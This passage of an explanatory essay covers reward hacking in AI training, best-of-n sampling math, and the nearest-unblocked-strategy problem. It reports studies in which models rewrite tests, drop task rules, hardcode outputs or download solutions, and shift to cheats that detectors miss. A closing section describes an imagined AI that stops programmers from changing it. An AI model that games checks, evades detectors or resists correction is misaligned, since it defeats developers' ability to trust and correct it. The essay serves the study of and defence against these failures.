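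The company that uses the outputs still needs them to work. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the check accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. On each try, the check accepts a right answer with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepts any answer at all with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the company makes *N* tries and picks at random among the accepted answers, Iyengar shows that it gets a right one with probability

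(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

More tries can raise this to at most *a*/*s*. Suppose the check accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 99% of accepted answers are right. On a hard task where the model is right once in 1,000 tries, only 8% of accepted answers are right. After 100 tries at that task, the company has a 5.5% chance of having a right answer and a 61% chance of having a wrong one that passed the check.

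*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern in programming tasks. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so a program that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong. When wrong programs are penalized, extra attempts soon do more harm than good. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) compares the verdicts of human experts and language models on answers that had passed a check. The share of false passes grew with the number of attempts needed, and the language models underestimated that share.

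### Keeping the best output and training on it

In best-of-*n* sampling, a program generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The model does not change, so the next search starts over and takes as much computation as the last. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training language models, uses the scores to change the model, making outputs that passed more likely next time.

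Suppose a model cheats in one attempt in 10,000. Xiaomi used about 25,000 attempts in each training step for the models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), so a cheat that rare would turn up two or three times in the first step. If each round of training doubles the odds that the model cheats, it would cheat in 62% of attempts after 14 rounds.

*NOVA* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems that keep accepted outputs and build on them, where each wrongly accepted output influences later ones and can make the same error more common. Cheating can also spread to other tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model only to cheat on code raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Unlike a missed malware variant, which leaves the virus writer's goals unchanged, a missed exploit in training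 may change how the model behaves on other tasks.

Researchers measure how far a method has moved a model's outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the method has made the outputs it produces. For best-of-*n*, the usual formula is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

To derive the distance, let *u* be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given output. Best-of-*n* selects that output only if the other *n* − 1 all score lower, so it becomes *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The distance is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, which is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With natural logarithms, it is 1.4 for 10 outputs, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Once *n* is large, each further increase of 2.3 requires ten times as many outputs.

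The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true distance can be far smaller than the formula gives. If a model has only two equally likely answers, for example, the distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large *n* is.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how output quality changes as a search goes further. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large model in place of the human raters. They trained smaller models to predict the large model's preferences, then searched for outputs that the smaller models scored highly. The large model's scores rose at first, then fell with more searching, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

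For best-of-*n*, the large model's score followed the formula *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* is the square root of the distance and *α* and *β* depend on the smaller model. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 outputs, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value when *d* is twice as large. If the peak came at 150 outputs, losing the whole gain would take about 25 million. Few people would pay for that many, so the cost of best-of-*n* limits the damage.

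Training isn't slowed in this way, because each step starts from the already changed model. In the same experiments, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Training also took a larger distance to get the same improvement, so distance alone isn't enough to compare the two methods.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but later work found much the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train on human preferences directly, without a separate scoring model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) concludes that the largest possible gain grows roughly with the square root of log *M* or of the distance, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the scoring model. Once the distance exceeds log *M*, further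 search brings no benefit. By this formula, doubling the maximum gain requires multiplying log *M* by four, for instance by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion, so collecting more of the same data is a very inefficient way to improve a check.

### The most similar plan still allowed

A developer who finds a bad output can forbid it, which is like adding a signature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that the system may then choose the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover, which he called the nearest unblocked strategy.

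Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps with household chores. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine, and after they penalise all known drugs, it starts to design a new one. When they forbid it to administer any mind-altering drug, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying people to do it, then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each ban works until the AI becomes capable of something the programmers hadn't thought of.

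The plan that the programmers ban was the best one by the AI's own measure, and a slightly different plan is likely to score almost as well. For this problem to recur, according to Arbital, the AI must be searching for whatever best achieves a goal, there must be too many possible plans for people to check them all, and the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they want. A programmer can list every square in noughts and crosses and ban the right ones, but can never make a complete list of harmful drugs.

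Developers now train models to maximise a test score and repair the test when a model exploits it. This is fairly close to building a system that maximises a simple goal and then patching it with penalties. A reader objected in the comments that nobody was likely to do that, since the design looked hopeless. The developers' experience gives some evidence about whether repairs remove a behaviour or only make it reappear in another form.

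### What happens after a repair

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a setup in which a detector detects only some ways of cheating. An 8-billion-parameter model had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned both its answer and the code that tested the answer, so it could cheat by changing the code. The detector flagged the model when it replaced the test with one that always passed, but not when it removed the rule about using each number once.

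When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheating that the detector found, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the rule in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before this training. A developer relying on the detector would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

The same effect appeared in a much simpler task. A tiny model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The detector caught the first three words but missed "indeed". When training penalized the three detected words, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

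*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number game, reports better results with penalties. The model's real performance recovered and kept improving. The results probably differ because Ward and colleagues deliberately gave their detector a blind spot. A penalty can work well if the detector catches nearly every kind of cheating, but otherwise it pushes the model toward the kinds the detector misses.

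*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a much larger training run, in which teams of AI agents worked on tasks in 147 environments. The developers made 305 fixes to the code of 114 of them. In some programming tasks, the agents could find the solution in later versions of the project. The developers removed those versions, but in one later audit, agents had downloaded the solution from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The developers then restricted which internet addresses the agents could reach.

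In another task, the agents had to write a compiler, which translates source code into a program a computer can run. One agent ran an existing compiler on the sample programs and stored the results in a table. The developers had expected this trick, so the grader renamed variables and changed the spacing before each test. But the table ignored names and spacing, much as a spam filter ignores the separators in "c-a-s-i-n-o". It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

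The developers then changed the programs more deeply, for example by writing the same numbers in different ways, and the table missed 98.6% of the changed programs. They consider generating new programs for each test to be the complete solution. Here the developers produce the variants and the cheating agent depends on a fixed list, so the ease of making variants helps the defender.

Before training *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's researchers had a separate AI agent look for ways to cheat in each environment. They fixed the weaknesses it found and ran it again, repeating this as it found new ones until it found none. During training, they also gave no reward to attempts with confirmed cheating, and the share of such attempts stayed below 2% throughout.

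That is a good result, although 2% of 25,000 attempts would still be 500 cheats in a single training step. The figure also excludes undetected cheating, the kind that increased in the experiment by Ward and colleagues.

Simple repairs can be very effective against models that don't get a chance to adapt. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with possible shortcuts, such as reading a file that contained the answers. Measures such as restricting file access and checking each step cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without significantly reducing success on the tasks. The models received no further training in the repaired environments, so the test doesn't show how long the improvement would last. Thaman expects such repairs to help less as models improve.

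Every model also cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, even though the available shortcuts were the same. The cheating rate of OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed a similar effect during training. They let two small models rewrite the tests for programming problems. The models' first attempts at cheating mostly failed because they wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. The models then tried to solve the problems honestly for a while, but they rarely succeeded. After about 25 training steps, they returned to cheating, this time with tests that printed a message and always passed. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them honestly, while the other still returned to cheating.

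That experiment suggests that how long a repair lasts depends partly on how much reward the model can earn by doing the task properly, although the experiment itself involved no repairs. If the model can earn enough that way, training is less likely to favour the next exploit.

### AI systems that make the repairs

Repairs are also becoming cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five AI agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each on one graphics processor for about 30 minutes, and shared their results. A separate program scored the retrained models and rejected any method that significantly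 reduced general ability.

For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. A proposal that took one person the maximum eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents' best methods beat the best human proposals for all seven behaviours the people worked on. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' best result also came from about 150 scored methods, so part of their lead may be luck.

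Each behaviour needed several tests, because methods the agents developed against only one did not carry over to others. Programs that write signatures have the same problem when they have too few samples.

The agents sometimes searched for a passing score themselves. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, which is best-of-*n* sampling applied to the test. None of the methods reported as successful came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that future agents might try harder to avoid detection.

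The study shows that automation can reduce *S* for known behaviours with good tests. An unknown or very rare behaviour has no test, so the agents have no result to improve. Failures that appear only after days of work would also need experiments much longer than 30 minutes. Automation could therefore greatly reduce *S* for the failures that developers understand best but barely reduce it for the others.

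### What developers can do that antivirus companies can't

Unlike antivirus companies, whose scanners anyone can buy, AI developers own both the check and the system it checks, so they can withhold information about why an output failed. *Avalon-M1* reports that 60 of its environments revealed part of the correct answer to the agents, most often through feedback or error messages. The developers then limited the feedback to scores, counts and whether the answer was correct.

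Training needs a score, so developers cannot remove feedback altogether, but they can keep a separate test out of training and use it only at the end. That test becomes less reliable if a developer keeps retraining until a model passes. If it wrongly passes 5% of bad models, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 independent bad models gets through. Chen and colleagues used their hidden test to choose among the leading methods, so they ran a further test that they had not used to make any choice.

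Ward and colleagues used a detector during training without making it part of the score. They added two sets of parameters to the model. When the detector flagged an attempt as cheating, training changed only one of the sets, and they removed that set after training. Cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Since evading the detector earned no extra reward, training did not favour the kinds of cheating the detector missed. The main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the method may work less well on larger ones.

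Developers can also limit the number of tries. If a system may produce only ten outputs for a task, a check that misses one bad output in 10,000 lets a bad one through in at most 0.1% of tasks. But these misses add up across many tasks. At ten outputs per task, a service that handles a million tasks a day produces ten million outputs. If 1% are bad, about ten bad outputs get through each day.

Unlike an antivirus company, which cannot see a virus writer's intentions, an AI developer can examine the numbers inside a model as it works. Wu and Tang compared these numbers for pairs of ordinary sentences, one about taking a shortcut and one not, and used the difference to score attempts at programming problems. A randomly chosen cheating attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time. Reducing the reward for high-scoring attempts suppressed cheating during training. However,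 this makes the score part of what training optimises, so with enough training the model might learn to cheat in ways the score does not detect.

Perhaps the largest difference is that developers can change what an AI system tries to do, while antivirus companies can't do much to make virus writers less interested in writing viruses. Thaman compared two models that DeepSeek had built from the same base model. The version trained mainly on examples cheated in 0.6% of tests, and the one trained by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%. Other parts of the training also differed, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause.

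### When a single escape is too many

With most malware, defenders can use a sample from a few infected computers to write a signature that protects the rest. This also works for AI systems if people can survive the early escapes and correct the system afterwards.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 bad outputs a day and its check misses one in 10,000. Each missed output costs $1,000 to clean up and leads to a repair that halves the check's miss rate. After ten misses, the developer has spent $10,000 on cleanup, and the check misses only about one bad output in ten million. But if a single miss does irreversible harm, there is a 63% chance of that harm on the first day, and a cheap repair afterwards can't undo it.

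Arbital's imaginary AI eventually becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from changing it. It then finds another plan they had not banned, altering people's brains to make them feel extreme happiness, and nobody can add a penalty for it. Arbital therefore recommends that an AI choose only from kinds of plans that people have approved, rather than from everything they have not forbidden.

*Avalon-M1* applied this idea on a small scale to get agents to write programs from scratch. For one language, the grader accepted only components from known sources, and for another it rejected any build instructions it didn't recognise. A list of approved plans can stop a harmful plan that nobody has seen before, but it also blocks useful new ones.
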